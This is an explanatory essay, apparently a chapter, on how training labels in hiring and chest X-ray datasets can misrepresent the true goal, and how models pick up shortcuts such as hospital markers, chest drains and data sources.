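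The exploring model's hiring rate was slightly lower than the supervised model's, possibly because it tried less certain candidates. The benefit should come later, especially if the applicants or the job change. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' hiring potential over time and found that exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively. The extra diversity isn't guaranteed to last, because as the bonuses shrink, a group keeps its higher share only if its members do well.

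The comparison used old records, so neither model affected who got an interview. If the exploring model selected fifty theatre graduates but the firm had interviewed only five of them, the model could learn only from those five.

### The outcomes nobody recorded

Li and colleagues measured an applicant's quality by whether the firm hired them, which is also a manager's decision, made at a later stage. If the managers who made offers preferred people like themselves, a model could triple the hiring rate by predicting that preference well. For a small number of hires, the researchers also had performance ratings and promotion records. These were more closely related to the models' scores than to the recruiters' preferences, but the evidence is noisy and the ratings may also be biased.

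Cowgill's experiment went further, because it gave interviews to people whom the screeners would have rejected and measured how productive those who were hired were on the job. But it has no outcomes for applicants whom both the screeners and the algorithm rejected, so if both overlooked the same kind of good engineer, the data would not show it.

Another way to get labels for applicants whom a firm rejected is to follow their later careers. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a working paper from Monash University, tracked applicants this way and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did. But these labels also depend on the decisions of other employers, who may share the first firm's prejudices.

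A firm could collect some of the missing labels by interviewing a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject, and hiring those who pass. These interviews would take skilled employees away from other work, and most would probably not lead to a hire. The firm would still learn how well people do the job only for those it hired.

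## What do the labels on radiology scans stand for?

In the largest public collections of chest X-rays, most labels come from software that searched radiologists' reports for signs of disease. Scans can look like a safer source of labels than hiring records because a hospital usually has a radiologist's report on every scan, while a firm rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job.

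### From a cough to a 1 or a 0

Pneumonia fills some of the air spaces in the lungs with fluid, which usually shows up on an X-ray as a pale patch. Early in the illness there may be no patch, or the heart may hide it. A patch doesn't prove pneumonia either, because bleeding or fluid caused by heart failure can look much the same.

A radiologist then reads the image. She may overlook a faint patch, but she knows things the image can't show, such as the man's fever and why his doctor ordered the scan. Her report usually describes what she saw in a findings section and gives her conclusion in a section called the impression. She is writing for the doctor, so she may leave out anything that won't affect the man's treatment.

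To turn the report into labels, software looks for the names of findings and tries to work out whether the radiologist confirmed each one, ruled it out or was unsure. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example of a mistake. A radiologist concluded that there was "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" (consolidation is the filling of air spaces in the lung), but the software labelled the X-ray as showing pneumonia.

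Small losses at each step add up. If nine in ten pneumonias show on the image, radiologists notice nine in ten of those and mention nine in ten of the ones they notice, and the software detects nine in ten of those mentioned, then only 66% of the pneumonias get a label of 1. Mistakes like the one in the lymphoma case add false positives. The software also normally gives one set of labels to a whole examination, so an X-ray taken from the side can have a label for something visible only from the front.

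### How public datasets treat doubt and silence

Researchers have trained a large share of chest X-ray models on four public datasets:

| Dataset | Images | Hospital | Who or what labelled the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | Software |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | Stanford Hospital, California | Software |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | The same software as for CheXpert |
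| PadChest | 160,868 | Hospital San Juan, Spain | People for 27%, a neural network for the rest |

The CheXpert software gives most findings one of four codes: 1 for present, 0 for absent, −1 for uncertain, and a blank if the radiologist didn't mention the finding. ChestX-ray14 and PadChest instead list the findings for each image. If a collapsed lung isn't on the list, a developer can't tell whether the radiologist ruled it out or never mentioned it.

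Developers must also decide what to do with uncertain cases. They can drop them, count them as 0 or 1, or make them a separate category. Suppose ten patients have the same doubtful patch, five of them have pneumonia, and the radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" for all ten. Depending on whether the developers count doubt as 1 or 0, the model learns to predict a pneumonia probability of 1 or 0 for such patches, although the true probability is 0.5. Rafferty and Rajan note that ChestX-ray14 often reduces doubt to a yes or no. They prefer to keep uncertain labels but acknowledge that researchers have not reached a consensus.

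To check the software's labels, Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 images from each of two datasets, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, including 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels they reviewed, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. Agreement was especially low for pneumonia (15% to 45%) and for pneumothorax (20% to 40%), which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse.

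These percentages overstate the errors in the datasets as a whole, because rare labels counted as much as common ones. If each label is weighted by its frequency in the researchers' MIMIC-CXR data, agreement rises to about 69% and 73%. The figures for lung cancer, between 15% and 40%, may also understate how accurate the original labels were. Rafferty and Rajan renamed that label from "lung lesion", and a radiologist could reject "cancer" for an image that does show a lesion.

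The two radiologists disagreed on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disputed X-rays were hard to read. But the written reports were mostly consistent with the radiologists' corrections. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label for 70 images, and the report matched the correction for 64 of them. In MIMIC-CXR, the report matched for 61 of just over 70. So the software had introduced most of the errors, often by mistaking a statement that ruled out a condition for a diagnosis of it. Better software could remove many of these errors, but it couldn't correct a report that was wrong or incomplete.

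### Ways of establishing the right answer

Developers who want something better than one radiologist's report have several reference standards to choose from. They differ in cost and in what they establish:

| Reference standard | Typical cost | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | A few minutes per image | What one trained person saw or concluded | Her own slips and habits |
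| A panel with an adjudicator | Several radiologists' time for every image | What experts think the image shows | Anything the image doesn't show |
| CT scan or biopsy | Scanner time and radiation, or a procedure with some risk | Much finer anatomical detail, or the type of tissue | Patients whom nobody sent for the test |
| Later course of the illness | Months or years of follow-up | Whether the disease appeared or got worse | Illness that went away, and patients who left |

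A panel mainly reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three radiologists each miss 20% of pneumonias independently, a majority of them will miss only about 10%. But if a pneumonia is invisible on the X-ray, all three will miss it, and adding more readers won't help.

A biopsy can settle whether a lump is cancer, but doctors order one only when something looks suspicious. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour, the patient may never have a biopsy, and a dataset limited to biopsied patients would then leave that tumour out. This is the selective-labels problem from hiring, with the radiologist in the manager's place. Following patients for longer can reveal some missed tumours, but it is less useful for pneumonia, because a patient may recover with or without a correct diagnosis.

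### Labelling the image or the report

*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) compared labels based on images with labels based on reports for the same patients. The study used 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals, taken between 2019 and 2021, and their original reports. Two consultant radiologists independently labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Because people read the reports, software errors can't explain the differences between the two sets of labels.

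The table shows how one consultant labelled the reports, with the panel's positive image labels in the last column. Atelectasis is the partial collapse of lung tissue, and a pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

| Finding | Report: present | Report: absent | Report: uncertain | Not mentioned | Image panel: present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 7 | 121 | 1 | 521 | 4 |
| Pleural effusion | 92 | 100 | 3 | 455 | 136 |
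| Consolidation | 154 | 132 | 13 | 351 | 106 |
| Atelectasis | 58 | 2 | 0 | 590 | 165 |

People who label images have to give an answer for every finding, and the panel recorded 640 of the 650 images as free of pneumothorax. The radiologists who wrote the reports ruled it out for only 121 images and didn't mention it for 521. Treating an unmentioned pneumothorax as absent is fairly safe, because the panel found only four cases. Doing the same for atelectasis is much less safe, because the panel found it in 165 images. The radiologists hardly ever wrote that atelectasis was absent, so when they didn't mention it, that could mean either that there was none or that it wasn't worth reporting.

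Leaving out reports that don't mention a condition can make it too common in the training data. Of the 60 remaining reports with a clear statement about atelectasis, 58 are positive, so a model would learn from data in which 97% of patients have it. Labelling the reports that don't mention it as 0 lowers the share to 9%. For pneumothorax, the same choice lowers the share only from 5% to 1%.

Fytas and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly.

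| Finding | Two consultants, images | Two consultants, reports | Image panel and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |

The consultants agreed closely about the reports, but this shows only that the reports were clear, since two people can agree on what a colleague wrote even if the colleague was wrong. They agreed almost perfectly about which reports described consolidation, yet the image panel didn't confirm 63% of the cases that one consultant found in the reports. The senior radiologist thought that many disagreements came from the missing patient histories. Radiologists often use a patient's history to choose between lung opacity, a broad term for any area that looks denser than it should, and consolidation, which is more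 specific.

The panel's labels aren't reliable for every finding either. One consultant saw atelectasis in 44 images and the other in 165. The final labels have the same numbers of positive, negative and uncertain cases as the second consultant's, so the senior radiologist apparently sided with that consultant throughout. A different pair of consultants might have led to quite different reference labels.

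Even two parts of one report can give different labels. Fytas and colleagues also had radiologists separately label the findings and impression sections for 735 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. Agreement between the two sections was only 0.33 for pleural effusion and 0.20 for atelectasis. An impression is a short conclusion, so it often omits things described in the findings.

### How the reference changes a model's score

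Fytas and colleagues tested 34 models on the Cambridge images. Nearly all the models had learned from reports in some form, yet the average AUC for consolidation was lower against the report labels (0.71) than against the image panel (0.77). This can happen because a radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever can write "consolidation" where the image alone would justify only "opacity", and a model that sees only the image can't reliably reproduce that judgement. For atelectasis, the average was 0.65 against the panel and 0.65 or 0.68 against the reports, depending on who had labelled the reports.

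The models' ranking also changed with the labels. For consolidation, the model that ranked first on the image labels, with an AUC of 0.90, ranked thirteenth on the report labels, with 0.77. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. The ranking hardly changed for pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without the patient's history.

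Part of this reshuffling could be chance. On the image labels for atelectasis, the first and ninth models scored 0.77 and 0.73, and their margins of error overlap. The drop from 0.90 to 0.77 is harder to attribute to chance. Fytas and colleagues caution that when a model appears to outperform radiologists, its answers may just be closer to the convention used to label the test scans.

Image labels suit a test of whether a model can find what is visible on an X-ray, and report labels suit a test of whether it reaches the conclusion a radiologist would give a doctor, so the study doesn't recommend one kind for every purpose. A hospital that wants to know whether the man with the cough has pneumonia may need more than either kind of label. The study's annotators all came from one institution, and radiologists elsewhere may use the terms differently.

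### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

A label can also come from the patient. Radiologists commonly grade arthritis in knee X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, a measure of severity that doctors developed decades ago in White British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from causes outside the knee, such as stress, or from knee damage that the grade doesn't measure.

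Pierson and colleagues tested these explanations in a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine*. They trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported in each knee, using 25,049 observations of 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. Since the network's only input was X-rays, any pain it could predict had to be related to something in the image. The researchers also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*.

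On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. The gap was still 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from radiologists, but 6.1 among those with the same score from the network. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%, or 4.7 times as much. Because the sample was limited, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3.2 to 11.8. Compared with the grade, the network's score also accounted for twice as much of the pain gap between richer and poorer patients, and 3.6 times as much of the gap by education.

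The network predicted pain better than the grade did even among patients of the same race. This is evidence that it didn't simply work out patients' race from the X-rays, as the admissions model picked up gender from essays, and predict more pain for Black patients. Stronger evidence comes from a network the researchers trained without any Black patients. It couldn't have learned a link between being Black and having more pain, yet it still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade. Networks trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much on average, so a representative sample added to the improvement from changing the label.

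Pain is an imperfect label too, because people describe similar pain differently and pain depends on more than the joint. The network explained only 16% of the variation in individual pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. The researchers couldn't say which features of the knee it used. They also simulated using the network's score instead of the grade to decide who might be eligible for a knee replacement. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%, but the study couldn't show whether surgery would help those patients.

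*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the network as a way to remedy health disparities, in contrast to the health-cost model, whose label understated Black patients' illness. Few hospitals could easily copy the method, because most lack the labels it needs. According to slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, every hospital's archive has X-rays with radiologists' readings, but X-rays paired with patients' own accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

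### Do models miss more illness in some groups?

A model underdiagnoses a patient when it classifies someone with a disease as healthy, which could delay treatment. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang, McDermott and colleagues (2021) trained models on three large chest X-ray datasets and on a combination of several sources. They found that the models more often underdiagnosed patients from groups that health care has often served badly, such as women, Black patients and poorer patients. The rate was higher still for people in more than one of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

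The researchers had to count the models' mistakes using test labels from the same datasets, so those counts don't show that the models copied doctors' tendency to overlook illness in these patients. Suppose 100 women have a lung disease and doctors miss it in 30 of them. A model that learns to make the same mistakes classifies those 30 as healthy, and it also misses the disease in 7 of the other 70. Its true rate of underdiagnosis is 37%, but the test shows only 10%, because the 30 women are labelled "healthy" and the model's answers for them are counted as correct.

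Label errors can also make the problem look worse than it is. Suppose the labels record 100 women as ill, but 20 of them are healthy because the software misread statements in their reports that ruled out illness. The model misses 8 of the 80 women who are ill and correctly classifies 16 of the 20 who are healthy. The test counts all 24 as missed illnesses, so the miss rate appears to be 24% when it is 10%.

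Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) made this objection in a published comment, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. The test images came from a random split of the same data as the training images, so they had the same biases. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell how much of a measured gap comes from the model unless they know what those biases are. Even with accurate labels, the cause would be unclear, because the groups may differ in age or in how ill they are when they reach the hospital. A model will probably miss more disease in a group with milder cases, even if it treats every image alike. Models may still underdiagnose these groups, and the true gap could be larger than the measured one.

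Rafferty and Rajan also compared patient groups, using a model they trained separately on three datasets. It did worse for women than for men in all three, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 in CheXpert, 0.90 and 0.93 in ChestX-ray14, and 0.91 and 0.96 in PadChest. They link such gaps to groups being underrepresented in the data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because women made up 53% of the PadChest patients. People over 65 made up 63% of them, yet the model's AUC was 0.82 for this group and 0.97 for those between 40 and 64.

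In CheXpert and PadChest, the model detected a slightly larger share of positive labels in women than in men, but it also raised more false alarms for women. These figures are averages that include the label "no finding", for which a positive answer means healthy, so they don't measure underdiagnosis directly. They also depend on the datasets' own labels, and in CheXpert the two radiologists had rejected about half of those they checked. Finding out which patients the models misdiagnose would take a reference standard that doesn't come from the same reports and covers enough people in every group.

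## Can a model learn the wrong thing from correct scan labels?

A model can learn the wrong thing even if every label is right. An X-ray shows signs of disease, but also traces of the machine that took it, the way the patient was positioned, and any tubes the doctors had already put in. If one of these correlates with the label in the training data, gradient descent will increase the weight on it, because doing so lowers the loss just as it would for a real sign of disease. A cue that predicts the label but isn't what the model is meant to detect is called a shortcut.

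### Two hospitals with different pneumonia rates

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 of them from patients with pneumonia, and hospital B supplies another 1,000, only 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. All 2,000 labels are correct. A model could ignore the lungs and base its score only on which hospital made the scan, which it might detect from the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side. Such a model would reach its lowest loss by giving every scan from A a pneumonia score of 0.30 and every scan from B a score of 0.02.

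Pairing each of the 320 pneumonia scans with each of the 1,680 others gives 537,600 pairs for the AUC:

| Pneumonia scan from | Other scan from | Pairs | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 294,000 | Pneumonia scan |
| A | A | 210,000 | Tie |
| B | B | 19,600 | Tie |
| B | A | 14,000 | Other scan |

Counting ties as half, the AUC is (294,000 + 229,600 / 2) / 537,600, or 0.76. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.50. A held-out test set from both hospitals would give an AUC of 0.76 and hide the problem. At the earlier threshold of 0.1, the model would flag all 1,000 patients at A and miss all 20 pneumonia cases at B.

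For any yes-or-no cue that is more common among the positives, the calculation shortens to

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of positives with the cue − share of negatives with the cue)

Here the cue is "made at hospital A", and the shares are 300/320 and 700/1,680.

In practice, models usually combine a shortcut with real signs of disease. Suppose a faint patch is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with this patch has a 56% chance of pneumonia at A and a 6% chance at B. Both figures are correct, so using the hospital improves the model's predictions as long as its patients come from A and B. But if a third hospital installs the model and its scans happen to look like B's, the model will give its patients with a faint patch about a 6% chance of pneumonia, however common pneumonia is there.

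### Pneumonia models at other hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, found this problem in real data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested them on images held out from training. These are the AUCs:

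| Trained on | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on scans from both hospitals seemed excellent on the combined test set, with an AUC of 0.931. Within each hospital, though, it was no better than a model trained on that hospital's scans alone. Much of its combined score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the scans only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861.

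Performance at an outside hospital was significantly worse in three of the five comparisons. In the other two, both involving Indiana, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

Another network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. It relied heavily on the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. Most regions of an NIH image were also enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the tokens wouldn't have hidden the source.

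Training at a single hospital doesn't remove the risk either. Among Mount Sinai's portable X-rays, a network could distinguish ward images from emergency department images without error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

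Some of the labels in this study were wrong. The software for Mount Sinai counted pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility. This raised the recorded pneumonia rate there and may explain part of the drop between hospitals.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube put through the chest wall to let the trapped air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the ChestX-ray14 collection. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

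The radiologist then recorded which test images contained a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall AUC of 0.87 did not show this difference, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

Relying on the drain defeats the model's purpose, because a drain shows that a doctor has already found and treated the collapsed lung. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless, so a hospital would want warnings about the cases nobody has noticed. The network was worst at those cases. "Collapsed lung" may be the correct label for both kinds of image, but the sample consisted mostly of patients who no longer needed the warning.

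The gap doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain. Lungs that need one have probably collapsed further, which would make them easier to recognise anyway. A test at another hospital might not show whether it did, because doctors there use drains too.

### COVID-19 models that recognised the source

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays and reported excellent results. They often took all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another. The University of Washington's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), calls this "worst-case confounding". In the formula above, the cue's share is 1 among the positives and 0 among the negatives, so a model that only recognises the source gets a perfect AUC.

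In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to see what they learn. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from ChestX-ray14. The negative labels were almost certainly correct, because the NIH had taken those X-rays between 1992 and 2015, before the disease existed. The second dataset took both kinds of image from one region of Spain, but from separate collections.

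Models trained on either dataset scored almost perfectly on held-out images from the same dataset and much worse on images from the other. DeGrave and colleagues report that AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for models trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for models trained on the other. Simpler models also did worse on the other dataset. AUC fell even when models were scored only on the COVID-19 cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain the drop.

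The models relied partly on text markers and on how high the patient's shoulders were in the picture. Replacing the marker in one negative image with the marker from a COVID-19 image raised the estimated probability of disease from about one in a million to 50%.

Even the scores of 0.70 and 0.76 may overstate the models' ability to detect COVID-19. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could still raise scores there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the models' performance. The models probably did little harm to patients, since DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent". Several hospitals had installed at least one of them, but possibly only for research.

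### Evidence from a newer kind of model

These experiments are five to eight years old, and many developers have since turned to vision-language models, which learn from images together with text such as radiologists' reports. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (August 2026) looked for shortcuts in one of these models. They attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network. They kept the network fixed and trained only the probes to detect collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14.

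The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 for images with a drain and 0.812 for images without one. The gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 in the older study, but the two may not be comparable. Pedersen and colleagues also split the images without a collapsed lung by whether they showed a drain, and they appear to have scored each group separately. If so, every image used to calculate the 0.840 contained a drain, so the probe couldn't have used the presence of a drain to tell which images showed a collapsed lung.

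By their counts, a drain appears in 63% of the test images with a collapsed lung and in 46% of the others. By the formula above, a model that looked only for drains would have an AUC of 0.59, so most of the final probe's overall AUC of 0.839 must come from something else in the images. This calculation depends on the accuracy of the drain labels. Software produced the labels for images without a collapsed lung, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

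The probes' confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks of the network and then rose, especially for collapsed lungs. In earlier experiments by other researchers, small artificial marks on an image had produced a similar late rise, so Pedersen and colleagues see it as a sign of a shortcut. But a collapsed lung is also confined to one part of the picture and might produce the same pattern. The final probe was also overconfident, but that could have other causes. Pedersen and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an earlier study, in which all six models tested of this type did better on X-rays with drains. Vision-language training evidently hasn't removed the problem, but the evidence doesn't show how much MedCLIP depends on drains.

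### Reading a patient's race from a scan

Models can also pick up facts about the patient that doctors don't expect an image to reveal. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, a task radiologists generally consider close to impossible. The AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images.

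The researchers tested several explanations but never found the feature responsible. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. The networks still predicted race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. For ultrasound videos of the heart, though, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports weaker predictions of race that didn't carry over well to other institutions and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics.

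This result doesn't show that diagnostic models make more mistakes for some races. Gichoya and colleagues trained these networks to predict race. A network trained to find pneumonia would learn to use race only if it helped to predict the pneumonia labels, which it could do even if all the labels were correct. Suppose 30% of one group's scans and 10% of another's show pneumonia, perhaps because the first group tends to reach hospital later. The faint patch from the earlier example would then mean a 56% chance of pneumonia in the first group and 25% in the second. At a hospital where the two rates were equal, a model that had learned this difference would raise too many alarms for one group or miss too many cases in the other.

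So a model that can recognise race could make unequal errors, but the ability alone doesn't show that it does. Gichoya and colleagues say their work "did not establish new disparities", but also that models appear to use this ability in ways that affect patients' health. They base that claim on earlier studies that found unequal accuracy, but the causes of that inequality are disputed. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes one possible cause, differences in disease mix between groups, by testing every group on the same mix.

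A performance gap between groups can also come from a shortcut that doesn't depend on the model recognising the group. In the CheXpert X-ray collection, men and women differ in how often they have a chest drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that a model detected collapsed lungs clearly better in one sex than in the other. When the researchers balanced the data by chest drain, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the drains caused much of the gap.

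The study of race shows that developers can't rely on deleting race from a scan, because nobody knows what to remove. People could find and remove the obvious cues to gender in résumés, although the redacted résumés still revealed it.

### Does more data solve the problem?

An obvious objection is that these researchers simply had too few scans, or scans from too few places. The two invented hospitals show when adding data helps. The table gives the AUC of a model that reads only which hospital made the scan:

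| Scans added to the original 2,000 | Total | AUC from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.76 |
| 9,000 more from each hospital, at the same pneumonia rates | 20,000 | 0.76 |
| 400 pneumonia scans from a third hospital that supplies nothing else | 2,400 | 0.89 |
| 400 pneumonia scans from hospital B | 2,400 | 0.50 |

Ten times as much data of the same kind leaves the shortcut as useful as before. The 400 scans from a third hospital make the shortcut more useful, because every scan from that hospital is positive, as in the COVID-19 datasets. The 400 scans from B raise its pneumonia rate to 30%, the same as A's, so the hospital no longer predicts the label. These scans must resemble B's other scans, though, because if they all came from one ward with its own machine, the model could learn to recognise the machine.

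Zech and colleagues ran a real experiment of this kind. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only the rates at the two hospitals. The third column of the table below applies the formula to those rates, and the last two give the measured AUCs of the trained networks.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
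|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced dataset gave the worst score on the hospitals it came from and the best score in Indiana, with the same amount of data. The margins of error for Indiana are wide and overlap, so the exact ranking there is uncertain. The gap between the last two columns is more certain. It was statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets and almost zero for the balanced one.

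More data can still help in other ways. The network trained on all the Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either network trained on one hospital's images, although it had an obvious shortcut available. It may have learned the real signs of pneumonia better from more examples, but these margins overlap too. In *Deep learning-based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images* (2021), networks also did better when trained on CT scans from several datasets, but their AUC fell close to 0.5 on a dataset they hadn't learned from.

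Adding a second hospital's X-rays to the training data can also lower accuracy for the worst-served group of patients. *When More is Less* (2023) found this after dividing patients into four groups, with and without the disease at each of two hospitals. Balancing the data sometimes hurt too, possibly because developers often balance a dataset by throwing scans away. To bring hospital A's pneumonia rate down to B's 2%, they would have to discard about 286 of its 300 pneumonia scans.

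Some models do work on data from outside their own hospital system. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the model's own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets, with different patients and scanner makers. These scores are lower than the 0.99 of the models that recognised their sources, but they stayed about the same on the outside data. At a fixed threshold, the model found only about half of the COVID-19 cases. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later checked the same three outside collections, which medical professionals had curated, and found no shortcuts based on sharpness or contrast. It found both kinds in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had put together.

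DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. This would weaken the link between hospital and disease. It wouldn't weaken the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs, because drains are used to treat collapsed lungs in every hospital. Breaking that link requires X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before the drain went in, and X-rays of patients who still have a drain after the lung has expanded again.

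## How can one tell whether the data represent the goal, and what can be done if they do not?

Most of the faults described so far would not lower a model's score on an ordinary held-out test, because the held-out examples usually get their labels from the same records or readers as the training examples. A high score shows that the model's outputs match those labels, but the labels may not represent the goal.

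Suppose a model matches a hiring panel's decisions on 950 of 1,000 held-out applicants, or 95%. The panel misjudged 100 of the 1,000, all of them women it rejected who would have done the job well. Because the only possible answers are hire and reject, each time the model disagrees with the panel it either corrects a mistake or makes a new one. If all 50 disagreements correct the panel's mistakes, the model misjudges 50 people. If none do, it repeats all 100 mistakes and adds 50 of its own. Its true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 85% to 95%, but its test score would be 95% in every case. A model that judged everyone correctly would score only 90%, because it would disagree with the panel about the 100 women.

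If the model disagrees with a share d of the panel's labels, and a share e of those labels are wrong, the model's true error rate lies between |d − e| and d + e. Testing the model on more decisions by the same panel would give a better estimate of d but no information about e.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) warn that label bias can easily go unnoticed when the training and test data share it. To measure its effect, they changed some of one group's positive labels to negative in seven public datasets, but only in the training data. The table shows three of their eight comparisons. The first four rows give the gap between the two groups in the share of positive test cases the model found.

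| Change to the training data | Chest X-rays, men and women | Income over $50,000, men and women | Employment, White people and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 20% of the second group's positives flipped | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| All of the second group's positives flipped | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Second group removed | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| AUC for predicting the group from the features | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

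For the X-rays, flipping a fifth of the women's positive labels widened the gap more than removing every woman from the training data. For employment, even flipping all the labels had little effect, probably because race is hard to infer from the features. In the admissions experiment, the effect also depended on how well the group could be inferred from the features. The test labels were "unbiased" only in the sense that the researchers hadn't altered them. The X-ray labels came from the ChestX-ray14 collection and still contained all the mistakes its software had made.

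### Comparing the label with the goal

The easiest check requires no model. The developers write one sentence stating the goal and another describing how each label came about, then compare the two. The comparison is easy to make in a tutorial with invented hiring data, published by the CDEI, a British government body that advised on data ethics. The stated goal is to predict whether someone should receive a job offer, but the label records whether past applicants received one. The tutorial explicitly assumes that the past decisions were biased. Its data contain equal numbers of men and women, but the men were hired at a much higher rate, so balancing the sample did not remove the difference in the labels.

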